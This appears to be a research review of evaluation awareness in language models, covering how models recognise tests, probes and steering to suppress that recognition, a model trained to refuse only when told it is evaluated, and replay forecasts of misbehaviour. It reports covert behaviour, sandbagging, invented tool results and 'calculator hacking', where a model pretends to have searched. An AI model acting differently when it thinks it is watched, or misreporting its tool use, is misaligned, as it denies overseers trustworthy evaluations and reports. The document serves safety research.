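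The 5.38% of production that seems to overlap with the tests may not really overlap, because a yes-or-no verdict can hide differences between the transcripts it groups together. If the classifier had given probabilities, it might have put schoolwork at 70% and scheming tests at 99.9%, and the overlap would have disappeared. Even if the two got the same score, a student's homework question has little in common with a scenario about sabotaging a safety evaluation. A developer who gives each flagged scheming transcript a weight of 0.054 is using it to represent homework. The share of production that the tests don't cover could therefore be well above 94.6%.

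The production sample came from ChatGPT and left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, OpenAI's coding tool Codex and the API, which other companies' software uses to access the model. Much of the real work that resembles SWE-Bench presumably happens in those excluded places. The classifier might flag real coding sessions more or less often than chats, so 5.38% may be the wrong figure to compare with the two coding benchmarks.

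Asking a model to classify items can also miss information in its internal activity. In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) asked 11 models whose weights anyone can download to classify 400 items, half from tests and half from deployment. Manek separately used a probe, which calculates a score for each item from the model's internal activity. The quality of a probe is the chance that it ranks a random test item and a random deployment item in the right order, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

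For Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, the probe reached 0.873, but the model's own answers were right only 50.8% of the time on the 60% of items where it gave a usable answer. Google's Gemma 2 2B didn't show this gap. The probe reached 0.756, and the model's answers were right 77% of the time. Manek reports the probe's best layer in each model, which slightly inflates the probe's results. These models are far smaller than GPT-5.2. Because GPT-5.2's verdicts on tests were already almost perfect, the result matters more for the flagged production conversations, where a probe might find a difference that the verdicts don't show.

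### Mentions of testing in the model's reasoning

GPT-5.2 writes out its reasoning, or chain of thought, before it answers. Williams and colleagues ran automated monitors over this text to find explicit statements that the model was in an alignment test, which checks whether it behaves as its developers intend. They found such statements in 26.8% of scheming transcripts, 1.2% of reward-hacking transcripts and 0.018% of production transcripts. As expected, they found none in the four groups of ability tests, which are not alignment tests.

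How often GPT-5.2 mentioned being tested varied widely across the scheming tests. The rate was 43.7% of transcripts in the set about sabotaging safety evaluations and zero in eight of the 15 sets. Yet the classifier identified every transcript in those eight sets as a test, except the one from Literature QA. The absence of such mentions in the model's reasoning is therefore poor evidence that a test is hard to recognise.

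A second monitor looked for metagaming, which is reasoning about how the work will be graded or overseen. A model can do this without concluding that it is in an alignment test. The rates were 61.9% for scheming tests, 76.0% for reward-hacking tests and 29.1% for SWE-Bench, compared with 0.12% in production.

The weights depend heavily on which measure the developer uses. If the developer sorts the scheming transcripts by whether GPT-5.2 mentioned an alignment test, about 73.2% of them contain no mention, compared with 99.98% of production transcripts. Each scheming transcript without a mention therefore gets a weight of about 1.37, and the effective sample size of the 10,000 transcripts is about 7,300. Sorting by metagaming gives about 3,800, and sorting by the classifier's verdict gave 1.1.

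If GPT-5.2 behaves differently only when it has written that it is in a test, the figure of 7,300 is roughly right, and the developer can give almost no weight to transcripts with such statements. If its behaviour depends on the format cues that the classifier used, whether or not it mentions them, the figure is misleading.

### Recognition in Claude's internal representations

Anthropic has tried to measure whether a model recognizes a test while it is responding. Language models represent text internally as long lists of numbers called activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another copy to rebuild the activation from that description. The second copy can rebuild the activation only if the description carries much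 of its information.

They applied this to Claude Opus 4.6. From each transcript, they picked 50 random tokens (words or parts of words) in the model's responses and produced a description at each. An automated grader checked whether each description referred to a test, and a transcript counted as showing recognition if at least one of the 50 did. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

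In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the descriptions showed recognition of a test on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-Bench, and in 16% of transcripts from a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding. Claude never said in the destructive-coding test that it might be in a test. The descriptions showed recognition in under 1% of real claude.ai conversations, which came from users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data.

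Real coding sessions are a closer comparison for a coding benchmark than chats are. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined 50 transcripts of Anthropic employees using Claude Code, the company's coding tool. The method flagged two, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations. With so few transcripts, the 95% interval for the share flagged is about 0.5% to 14%, so there is a clear gap between real coding and the benchmark, but its size is uncertain.

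The descriptions sometimes invent details that the text doesn't contain, and nobody can check directly whether a model recognised a test. The researchers therefore checked whether the measure changed when it should. They shifted Claude's activations in a direction associated with being tested, and the measured rate rose on all six tests they tried. Shifting them in the opposite direction lowered it. They also had Claude make the prompts of 11 tests sound more natural, for example by turning a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone who had just run the experiment. The rate fell or stayed the same on every test, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

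These checks support using the method to compare one test with another. But 26% shouldn't be read as an estimate of how often Claude recognises SWE-bench Verified, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn. Counting a transcript if any of 50 descriptions mentions a test is an arbitrary rule, and sampling more tokens could only raise the rate. In a test where Claude has the chance to blackmail an engineer, the method detected recognition less often than it appeared in Claude's written reasoning, apparently because the 50 tokens often missed the short passage where Claude mentioned being tested.

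The table sets the measures side by side.

| Measure | Model | Tests for misconduct | Software benchmark | Real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier reads the finished transcript | GPT-5.2 | 99.99% (scheming) | 100% | 5.38% |
| Reasoning mentions grading or oversight | GPT-5.2 | 61.9% (scheming) | 29.1% | 0.12% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | GPT-5.2 | 26.8% (scheming) | 0% | 0.018% |
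| Description of activations refers to a test | Claude Opus 4.6 | 16% (destructive coding) | 26% | under 1% |

The first and last figures in the software column measure different things, so they don't show that GPT-5.2 is four times as good as Claude at recognising tests. The first counts transcripts that a model can identify as tests when asked, and the last counts transcripts where a sample of the model's activity happened to show recognition. Claude might well score near 100% on the first measure.

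Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons for not just asking the model afterwards. A model that rereads the full transcript may combine clues it had not combined while responding, and it may not answer honestly. The first concern applies to GPT-5.2's verdicts, but the second is a weak one here, because a classifier trying to hide its ability would not have flagged nearly every test.

Outside auditors usually cannot use Anthropic's method because they have no access to a commercial model's activations. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) therefore ranks differences in behaviour first among four kinds of evidence, ahead of written recognition, internal recognition and sensitivity to particular cues. Auditors can measure behaviour from outside. Safety claims are also ultimately about behaviour, so recognition matters for them only if it changes what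 the model does.

### Later models

The newer evidence comes mostly from counting how often models' written reasoning shows awareness of being evaluated. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite a rate of roughly 9% for Claude Opus 4.7 in one of Anthropic's alignment tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) includes results from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. In Apollo's six test environments, Astra's reasoning showed this awareness in 41.1% of samples at the second-highest reasoning-effort setting, compared with 27.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%.

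Williams and colleagues used different environments, so the figures don't show a trend from GPT-5.2's 26.8%. OpenAI also compared two models by replaying 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with each. Astra's reasoning showed awareness in 9.6% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%. The rate in the original sessions was 0.76%, but those sessions came from several different models.

The UK AI Security Institute tested Astra in simulated cybersecurity challenges, using other language models to simulate the network and its tools. Astra's reasoning often raised the possibility that the environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. A classifier of finished transcripts cannot reproduce this situation, because Astra noticed the clues as they appeared during the task. The institute has not yet established how much noticing them influenced Astra's actions.

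Counts of how often a model writes that it is being tested may become harder to interpret. OpenAI found that Astra can control its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. If a later model mentions tests less often, the tests may have become more realistic, or the model may have stopped writing down what it recognises. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment, because Astra so often recognised tests and Apollo had only three days for testing.

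## Does behaviour depend on recognising a test?

A model's ability to tell tests from real use can be harmless. System A sees the formatting line in every test and never in deployment, but it fails equally often with and without the line, so its weighted test failure rate of 3.1% is also its failure rate in deployment. GPT-5.2's near-perfect accuracy at identifying tests therefore matters only if recognising a test changes what a model does.

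How well a model can tell the two settings apart limits how much its behaviour can change. If the best possible classifier, shown equal numbers of test and deployment inputs, is right 52.5% of the time, the overall failure rate can differ between the settings by at most five percentage points (twice 52.5%, minus 100%). For GPT-5.2 this limit is too high to be useful. Its verdicts alone separated scheming tests from production by 94.6 points, so the limit is at least that high. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) derives a similar limit from how much information a model's context carries about the setting. When the context reveals the setting completely, the formula gives a limit of 118 percentage points, which is above the largest possible difference of 100.

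### A model trained to act differently in tests

Santos-Grueiro also built a model that behaves like system B. He started from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and wrote two system prompts (instructions that come before the user's request). In one he told the model it was being evaluated, and in the other that it was deployed. He combined each prompt with the same requests from a publicly available safety dataset, and trained the model to print the label "refuse" after the first prompt and "comply" after the second. Training took 300 to 600 steps on one ordinary graphics card.

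On requests it had not seen before, the model printed the intended label every time under both prompts. An evaluator who always used the first prompt would see only refusals, just as they would with a model that refuses everywhere.

Santos-Grueiro then reworded the two prompts while keeping their meaning, and the model's behaviour fell apart:

| Meaning of the reworded prompt | "Refuse" | "Comply" | No valid label |
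|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | 458 | 0 | 982 |
| Deployment | 501 | 1 | 938 |

Only 15.9% of these outputs were correct. About four-fifths of the errors had no valid label, and the model printed "refuse" about a third of the time whichever setting the prompt described. It had learned to react to two exact texts and showed no sign of recognising tests in general. Santos-Grueiro instead interprets the drop from 100% as uncertainty about which of its two policies the model will select.

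His main theorem has the same structure as the proof about A and B, but it covers exchanges of several turns and concerns alignment, meaning the goals or rules that govern a model in every setting. If two hypotheses about a model predict the same responses in every exchange that the tests can contain, they give every possible set of test results the same probability, even if they predict different responses elsewhere. Good behaviour in the tests therefore shows only that the model is one of the policies that behave well in those tests.

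He illustrates the theorem with a simulated agent that has to cross a grid containing lava. Guardrails mark the bridge in every test layout but in only half of deployment layouts. One version of the agent always takes the safe path, while another takes a shortcut when there are few guardrails. Over 100,000 test episodes, the two failed 0.009% and 0.008% of the time. In deployment, they failed 0.024% and 48.4% of the time. The tests leave 50% of deployment uncovered, so their worst-case bounds on the failure rate would have run from about 0 to 50%. The second agent's failure rate was close to the upper bound.

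The theorem assumes that such a pair of hypotheses exists. The Llama model shows that one does for a real language model, and that ordinary training can produce it with few resources. It is weak evidence about models that nobody built for this purpose, because Santos-Grueiro trained it on opposite answers to the same requests, which developers do not normally do, and it printed labels where a normal model would write answers. He presents it only as proof that such models can exist, and does not claim to have found or produced deceptive intent.

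### What open models do when told about the setting

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) looked for the effect in 37 open models that they had not trained to react to tests. The models had 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and most were only moderately good at recognising tests. The researchers gave 35 of them 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public safety benchmark, and had another language model judge whether each response complied. They then repeated the requests with four different framings.

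With the original wording, the models complied with 18.0% of requests on average. Telling them in the prompt that a grader would assess the response lowered the average to 13.2%, and telling them that the situation was real lowered it to 12.2%. The other two framings left the average almost unchanged.

Mentioning a grader and insisting that the situation was real both lowered compliance, and insisting that it was real lowered it slightly more. If these models were careful mainly because they thought they were in a test, mentioning a grader should have lowered compliance, but insisting that the situation was real should have raised it. These averages could hide opposite effects in different models, but they do not support Nayan and colleagues' description of benchmark results as an optimistic limit on how safely a model will behave in deployment.

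A simpler explanation is that any sentence stressing the importance of the answer makes a model more careful. As a control, the researchers compared results on identical harmless prompts and found almost no difference, which rules out noise in their software. To test the simpler explanation, they would have needed to add sentences that raised the stakes without mentioning either testing or reality.

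Some individual models changed their behaviour a lot. The effect was statistically significant in 21 of the 140 combinations of model and framing. Calling the situation hypothetical raised compliance by 30 percentage points in Alibaba's mid-size Qwen2 7B model, while the largest drop under the other framings was 44 points. The scoring method also mattered, since a simple search for refusal phrases found only one significant effect among the same 140 combinations.

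Nayan and colleagues also gave one small reasoning model 2,587 pairs of prompts, each pair describing the same task once as real and once as hypothetical. The model refused outright 16.5% of the time when the task was real and 10.7% when it was hypothetical. Compliance rose only from 11.2% to 11.4%, because most of the refusals that disappeared were replaced by ambiguous answers.

Across all the models, those best at recognising tests changed their behaviour least when the framing changed (rank correlation −0.79, barely weaker after adjusting for model size). That would be surprising if recognition drove the framing effects. But a model might ignore what it is told about its setting and still respond to clues it notices itself.

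### Removing thoughts about tests from the reasoning

Researchers can test the effect of recognition more directly by changing what a model writes in its chain of thought. OpenAI and Apollo Research did this in tests for covert behaviour, where a model acts against its instructions and hides it. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that covert behaviour increased when the researchers suppressed reasoning about being in a test, and decreased when they introduced such reasoning. This is the pattern of system B, and it is better evidence of cause than a correlation because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves.

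The size of the effect is still uncertain. A passage in which a model considers whether it is in a test may also contain reasoning about the rules, so removing the passage would remove both. Deleting a similar amount of other reasoning would show how much this matters.

The error can also go the other way, because a model may recognise a test without saying so in writing. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6. When the UK AI Security Institute asked the model after an interaction whether it had been in a test, it identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned testing unprompted 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. If a model still recognises a test after its written thoughts about testing are removed, the experiment understates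 how much its behaviour depends on that recognition.

OpenAI and Apollo had also trained models not to scheme. The training reduced covert behaviour in tests but made the models more aware of their situation. Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that the models may therefore have improved partly because they recognised tests better, in which case the improvement would not fully carry over to deployment.

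Knecht and colleagues, cited by Donnelly and colleagues, found weaker effects. They added or removed statements about testing in the reasoning of open models, and the answers changed little or not at all. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues that different ways of thinking about an evaluation affect behaviour differently, so the total number of such thoughts is an unreliable target for suppression.

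### Steering the model's activations

Steering changes a model's activations directly, so it could in principle remove recognition that never appears in writing. The survey *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* lists suppressing awareness as one available mitigation. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions a case that shows the practical need. An outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned testing so often.

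Hua, Qin, Marks and Nanda developed one widely used method in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*. Heidari and colleagues, who reuse it, give the recipe. It starts with 16 pairs of prompts that differ in whether they announce a real user or an AI evaluator. For each pair, the researcher records the activations at the last token of both prompts and subtracts one from the other. The steering direction is the average difference:

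v = (1/16) Σ [a(real user) − a(AI evaluator)]

Here a is the list of activations at a chosen layer. While the model responds to a test, the researcher adds a multiple of v to its activations, which should push the model towards treating the test as real use.

Hua and colleagues tried this on a model they had trained to write type hints (notes in Python code about what kind of value a variable holds) in evaluations but not in deployment. Steering the model towards deployment reduced the type hints. Because they had built in the difference, they knew what the model's deployment behaviour should look like, which nobody knows in advance for an ordinary model.

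Donnelly and colleagues tested the same direction on another built model. They trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from Alibaba, to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it believed it was in an evaluation, without mentioning evaluation in its written reasoning. The table gives the percentage of answers that contained the symbol. The first four rows are benchmarks, and WildChat is a collection of real conversations.

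| Source of prompts | No intervention | Told it is deployed | Told it is not in an evaluation | Steered towards deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 99.7 | 98.3 | 0.1 | 90.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 99.9 | 97.9 | 0.5 | 79.1 |
| BBH | 63.2 | 61.0 | 0.9 | 37.9 |
| HarmBench | 5.0 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| WildChat | 14.8 | 7.6 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Steering nearly eliminated the symbol on tests where it was already uncommon, but left it in nine out of ten answers to MMLU, whose exam-style questions are easy to recognise. It therefore worked worst where it was most needed. Telling the model that it was not being evaluated worked far better, perhaps because the trained rule is about evaluations and no longer applies when the prompt says there isn't one. Such a prompt might work less well on a model whose behaviour depends less explicitly on recognising a test.

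### Controls that change the interpretation

A steering experiment can appear to succeed for reasons unrelated to recognising tests. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) instructed Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to do badly on 1,000 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. Its accuracy fell from 58.6% to 15.6%, and they measured how much of the lost 43 points each intervention recovered.

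Adding a sentence about deployment to the prompt recovered 83%, while steering along directions from probes recovered less than 5%. Steering with features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into components that people can often label, recovered 25% at best. A feature included as an unrelated control, labelled as Japanese emoticons and cutesy text, recovered almost as much, at 21.8%.

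The questions have four options, so random guessing gives an accuracy of 25%, which is 9.4 points above 15.6% and counts as a recovery of 21.9%. The emoticon feature may only have disrupted the model until it guessed. The best feature brought accuracy to about 26.4%, barely better than guessing, so it is poor evidence that steering restored the hidden knowledge. The model had also been told to do badly, so the experiment did not test whether it would have underperformed on its own after recognising a test.

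Nayan and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at three layers at once and measured how many of 200 harmful requests succeeded. This changed the success rate by 7.5 percentage points, while steering in random directions, as a control, had no such effect. The model became safer when they steered it towards deployment and less safe when they steered it towards evaluation, the opposite of what OpenAI and Apollo found. The two experiments used different models and measured different behaviour, so both results may be right. But a developer can't assume that tests always make a model look safer than it is.

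### What steering assumes in place of positivity

Positivity requires the tests to include each request x in its deployment form, with t = 0. Steering leaves t at 1 and tries to produce the same behaviour from inside the model. If g(x) is the failure rate on request x in a steered test, the developer estimates the deployment rate as Σ q(x) g(x). This is correct, whatever the mix of requests, only if

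g(x) = f(x, t = 0)

for every x in deployment. Three assumptions together would guarantee that. The indicator affects behaviour only through the model's belief about whether it is in a test, steering sets that belief to the value it would have in deployment, and steering changes nothing else that affects behaviour.

System B can violate the first assumption. If B fails without the formatting line because its training data always contained the line, beliefs about testing don't cause the failures. Even if steering changed the belief perfectly, the steered tests would still give 3.1% when the true rate is 30%.

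Suppose that B's behaviour does depend on such a belief, but steering changes the belief in only a quarter of the tests. The steered failure rate is then 0.25 × 30% + 0.75 × 3.1%, or about 9.8%. This is far below B's true rate, but the developer might take the rise from 3.1% as evidence that steering had revealed the true rate. System A could also have a steered failure rate of 9.8% if steering damaged its abilities enough to add 6.7 points of failures, and that figure would be far above A's true rate.

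Even when steering works, making a model believe that every conversation is deployment isn't quite right, because models sometimes mistake real use for a test. Donnelly and colleagues' model added its symbol to 14.8% of answers to real WildChat prompts. If a model is more careful when it makes this mistake, removing the belief everywhere overstates how often it fails in deployment.

Steering seems to change more than a model's belief about whether it is being tested. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), features related to sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) raised a model's awareness of evaluation about as much as features related to scheming did. A direction that appears to represent testing may therefore also represent a wish to please the tester. Stronger steering can also break the model. Heidari and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B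 sometimes returned empty responses, which they left out of its average scores. A developer who did the same when estimating failures would be averaging only over the requests that still got a response.

Large models may be harder to steer cleanly. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) describes an intervention that reduced evaluation awareness in models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, but notes that frontier models may spread the relevant information more widely and mix it with other meanings.

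Developers can check parts of the assumption. Steering along random or unrelated directions shows whether any disturbance of the same size would have had the same effect, and harmless tasks show whether the model has lost ability. Trying the method on a model built with a known difference in behaviour shows whether it can recover that difference, at least in such a model. Developers who have some real requests could also steer the model while it answers them. If the model already treats the requests as real, steering towards deployment should not change its behaviour, and any change would be a side effect.

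Checking whether steering has removed recognition in a particular conversation is the hardest part. Donnelly and colleagues used their symbol to test three families of methods for reading recognition from activations. The best version in each family had a median score between 0.63 and 0.72 over four sets of prompts, on the scale Manek used for probes, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Directions built from contrasting prompts, including Hua and colleagues' direction and one from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7, had medians of only 0.45 to 0.56.

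Heidari and colleagues found a similar gap in six open models. Their probe could distinguish test prompts from real conversations, but its score on a prompt barely correlated with whether the model wrote about being tested. In three of the four models they steered, steering towards evaluation increased such statements, as they had predicted. Steering towards deployment could hardly reduce them, because at least 93.9% of responses contained none before steering. Low rates of written awareness after steering are therefore poor evidence that the steering worked.

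### Srivastava's probe estimator

Srivastava proposes a different use for probes, which is to estimate how common triggers (the inputs on which the unsafe model behaves differently) are in deployment. The probe flags suspected triggers, and the method corrects for its mistakes. Let α₁ be the share of triggers that it flags and α₀ the share of other inputs that it correctly leaves unflagged. Then

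share of triggers = (share flagged − (1 − α₀)) / (α₀ + α₁ − 1)

Suppose a probe flags 80% of triggers and 5% of other inputs, so α₁ = 0.80 and α₀ = 0.95. It flags 350 of 1,000 deployment requests. The estimated share of triggers is (0.35 − 0.05)/0.75, or 40%, with a standard error of about two percentage points. If the model fails on 30% of triggers and 3.1% of other requests, its overall failure rate is 0.40 × 30% + 0.60 × 3.1%, or about 13.9%.

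The 40% depends on a sample of deployment requests, because test inputs would show only how common triggers are in the tests. Srivastava allows the developer to use an approximation of deployment, and shows that the resulting bias is at most the distance between the approximate and true distributions multiplied by the difference in failure rates. If the approximation gives the wrong probability to 10% of requests, the estimate here could be off by up to 2.7 points. But the developer may not know before release how close the approximation is.

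The 30% is harder to obtain. Srivastava estimates failure rates from scored test inputs, so the tests must include triggers, as positivity requires. If they include none, the developer knows only that triggers make up 40% of deployment and that the model fails on 3.1% of other requests. The overall failure rate could be anywhere from 1.9% to 41.9%, the worst-case interval for an uncovered share of 40%. A developer who can score the model's responses to the deployment sample could skip the probe and average those scores.

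Srivastava's formula for the failure rate on triggers is also wrong because it ignores how many inputs the probe flags. If 40% of the scored inputs were triggers, it would give 34.7% in this example when the true rate is 30%. The formula for the share of triggers does not have this problem, but it needs a probe that separates triggers well from other inputs. If the probe flags 30% of triggers and 20% of other inputs, the denominator is only 0.1, so an error of two percentage points in the share flagged becomes an error of 20 points in the estimated share of triggers.

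### The Evaluation Differential

Vishwarupe and colleagues define the Evaluation Differential, or ED, as the rate of some behaviour in test-like contexts minus its rate in contexts that resemble deployment:

ED = P_T − P_D

An average over test-like and other contexts cannot identify ED. Suppose an evaluator runs each task equally often in both kinds of context. A model that always shows the behaviour in test-like contexts and never in the others has an ED of 1. A model that shows it half the time in both has an ED of 0. Both models have an average of one half.

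The evaluator in this proof has sampled both contexts and then thrown away the record of which context each result came from. Keeping the record solves the problem, because the evaluator can then average the results for each context separately and subtract one average from the other. Systems A and B are harder to tell apart because every test includes the formatting line, so there is no second average to compute.

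An auditor who wants to measure ED therefore has to construct contexts that resemble deployment. If the model can distinguish these contexts from real use, the auditor has measured the difference between two kinds of test. Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks, such as competitive benchmarks and scenarios written to probe a model's weaknesses, have no defensible deployment version. The scoring must also work the same way in both contexts, because otherwise the judge could cause a difference in scores.

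They then consider what outside evidence about ED would do to a safety claim. Suppose a model schemes in 5% of tests, and its developer claims that it will scheme in at most 10% of comparable situations in deployment. Other evidence suggests that recognising tests lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, so ED is −20. Then

P_D = P_T − ED = 5% − (−20%) = 25%

and the claim is false even though the test result is well below the limit. The claim survives only if tests lower the rate by no more than five points.

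All the extra information comes from the assumed 20 points, which Vishwarupe and colleagues use for illustration. A steering experiment could suggest such a figure, subject to all the assumptions above. Some claims can be established without it, such as that a model can scheme under a test's conditions, which is proved if it schemes in even one such test, whatever ED is.

Using one model's deployment rate to estimate another's also requires assuming that either the difference or the ratio between test and deployment rates stays the same. Suppose an investigation establishes that one model schemes in 5% of tests and 25% of deployment, and a newer model schemes in 1% of tests. The newer model's deployment rate would be 21% if the difference of 20 percentage points carries over, which breaks the 10% limit, but 5% if the fivefold ratio does, which meets it. The newer model's test results are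 equally consistent with both rates.

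## OpenAI's replay of past conversations before release

A developer with records of real use can change the test prompts instead of changing the model's activations, as steering does. Before releasing a new model, OpenAI takes conversations that people had with an earlier model and has the new one answer them. Williams and colleagues call this deployment simulation. They used it to forecast how often new models would misbehave and compared the forecasts with what happened after release.

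### The five steps

OpenAI removes information that identifies users from recent conversations, then picks user messages from them at random. It deletes everything after the chosen message in each conversation, and the new model writes the next response. For example, if someone asked GPT-5.2 for a recipe and then asked it to halve the quantities, GPT-5.4 might receive the first request, GPT-5.2's recipe and the second request, and write its own reply.

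In the third step, an automated audit searches the new responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed. The developer then finalises the list, writes grading instructions for each kind and has another language model grade the responses. The forecast for each kind is the share of responses that show it. After release, the developer applies the same grading instructions to real conversations with the new model and compares the rates.

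### A different test distribution

Here an input x is a conversation up to the user's latest message. The test distribution p depends on what the testers chose to write in a conventional test, whereas in a replay it is the distribution of recent real conversations. If people use the new model as they used the old one, p equals the deployment distribution q, every importance weight is 1, and the developer can average the graded results without reweighting.

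Unlike reweighting, which only changes how much existing results count, replay produces new results on inputs that people sent. It would reveal system B's failures because no user types the formatting line, so no replayed request would contain it unless the replay software added one. With the usual mix of coding and advice, A would fail on about 310 of 10,000 replayed requests and B on about 3,000, so the developer would see the difference even without suspecting that the line mattered.

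GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of about 224,000 replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations and nearly all conventional tests. Reweighting the replays to match real use on these verdicts would give flagged conversations a weight of about 1.05 and the rest about 0.997. The effective sample size would be more than 99.9% of the number of replays, whereas the same calculation gave 10,000 scheming transcripts an effective sample size of about 1.1. GPT-5.2's reasoning included a statement that it was in an alignment test in 0.007% of replays and 0.018% of real conversations, so the replays looked slightly less like tests than real use.

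OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) goes further and states that models don't seem able to tell replayed conversations from real ones. The verdicts don't establish that, because the classifier had to choose between real use and an evaluation. It could give similar answers for replays and real conversations but still tell them apart if asked. The measurements also used GPT-5.2 replaying its own conversations, whereas in a forecast the earlier responses come from an older model, and a new model might notice the difference in style.

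This seems to matter little for ordinary chats. When GPT-5.4 replayed GPT-5.2's conversations, its reasoning mentioned being in an evaluation in 2.7 of every 100,000 responses, compared with 2.2 after release. The coding replays with GPT-6 Astra are less reassuring, since its reasoning showed such awareness far more often than the reasoning in the original sessions did.

### What the forecasts got right

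Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They forecast rates for GPT-5.4 in 20 categories. Eleven cover disallowed content, such as harassment or help with crime, and most of the others cover deception, such as inventing a tool's results. They also forecast rates for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively. OpenAI gives the median error as a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be 15 or about 6.7.

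Across 60 combinations of category and release, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the actual rates on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to achieve here because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others, so any forecast that gets this ordering roughly right will correlate well. For GPT-5.4, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the replay forecasts, compared with 0.87 for assuming that every rate would stay where it was for GPT-5.2.

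A developer deciding whether to release a model mostly wants to know what will get worse. OpenAI's existing evidence on this came from Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the real rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 (92%) and Challenging Prompts in seven (54%). Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts concern extremism, where neither the old nor the new model failed on any prompt, so it predicted no change. In the other ten cases, replay was right nine times and Challenging Prompts seven. Across all 27 cases, including small changes, replay was right 20 times and Challenging Prompts 16.

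Replay would also have revealed a new kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.1 called calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as though it had run a search. The researchers established this only in retrospect, and finding one fairly common behaviour is weak evidence that the audit would catch rarer ones. They also concluded that no new kind of misaligned behaviour occurred in more than about 0.003% of GPT-5.4's responses. This assumes that the audit finds every kind that appears at least ten times in 700,000 conversations.

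### What they got wrong

The table shows three of the better forecasts for GPT-5.4 and three of the worst, as rates per 100,000 responses.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
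| Presenting facts it has reason to think false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that replay would forecast these rates better than assuming no change from GPT-5.2. The data did not support it. Replay scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). If neither method were better, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to replay 66% of the time.

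The score depends on how improbable the observed count was under each forecast, so common misbehaviours dominate it. Replay's large gain on tool results almost exactly cancelled its large loss on false facts. Nobody has yet shown that replay forecasts rates better than the simplest alternative, but so few categories decided the outcome that this test doesn't show replay is useless for forecasting them.

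The researchers point out that replay was closer than assuming no change in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. The error from assuming no change is exactly the size of the change, so grouping categories by that size puts all its large errors in the first group and favours replay there. A developer can't group them this way before release. Replay does at least predict whether a rate will rise or fall, which assuming no change cannot do.

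The timing also weakens the evidence. The researchers registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. They then improved the replay software and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before they looked at the results from real use. The new forecasts beat rates estimated from Challenging Prompts, at first with p = 0.006. After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found and corrected an error in those estimated rates, which raised the p-value to 0.047, and they no longer call the result confirmatory. The p-value for the forecasts registered before release was 0.13.

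### Two sources of error

The forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21, while assuming no change would have been wrong by a factor of about three. To find out where such errors came from, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations after release. Write r(X → Y) for the rate when model X replays conversations with model Y, and r(X) for X's rate in real use. Then

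r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)]

The left side is the forecast divided by the actual rate. The first factor on the right compares GPT-5.4 in replay with the same model in real use on conversations from the same period, so any difference beyond sampling noise comes from the replay environment. In the second factor, the model and environment stay the same and only the conversations change.

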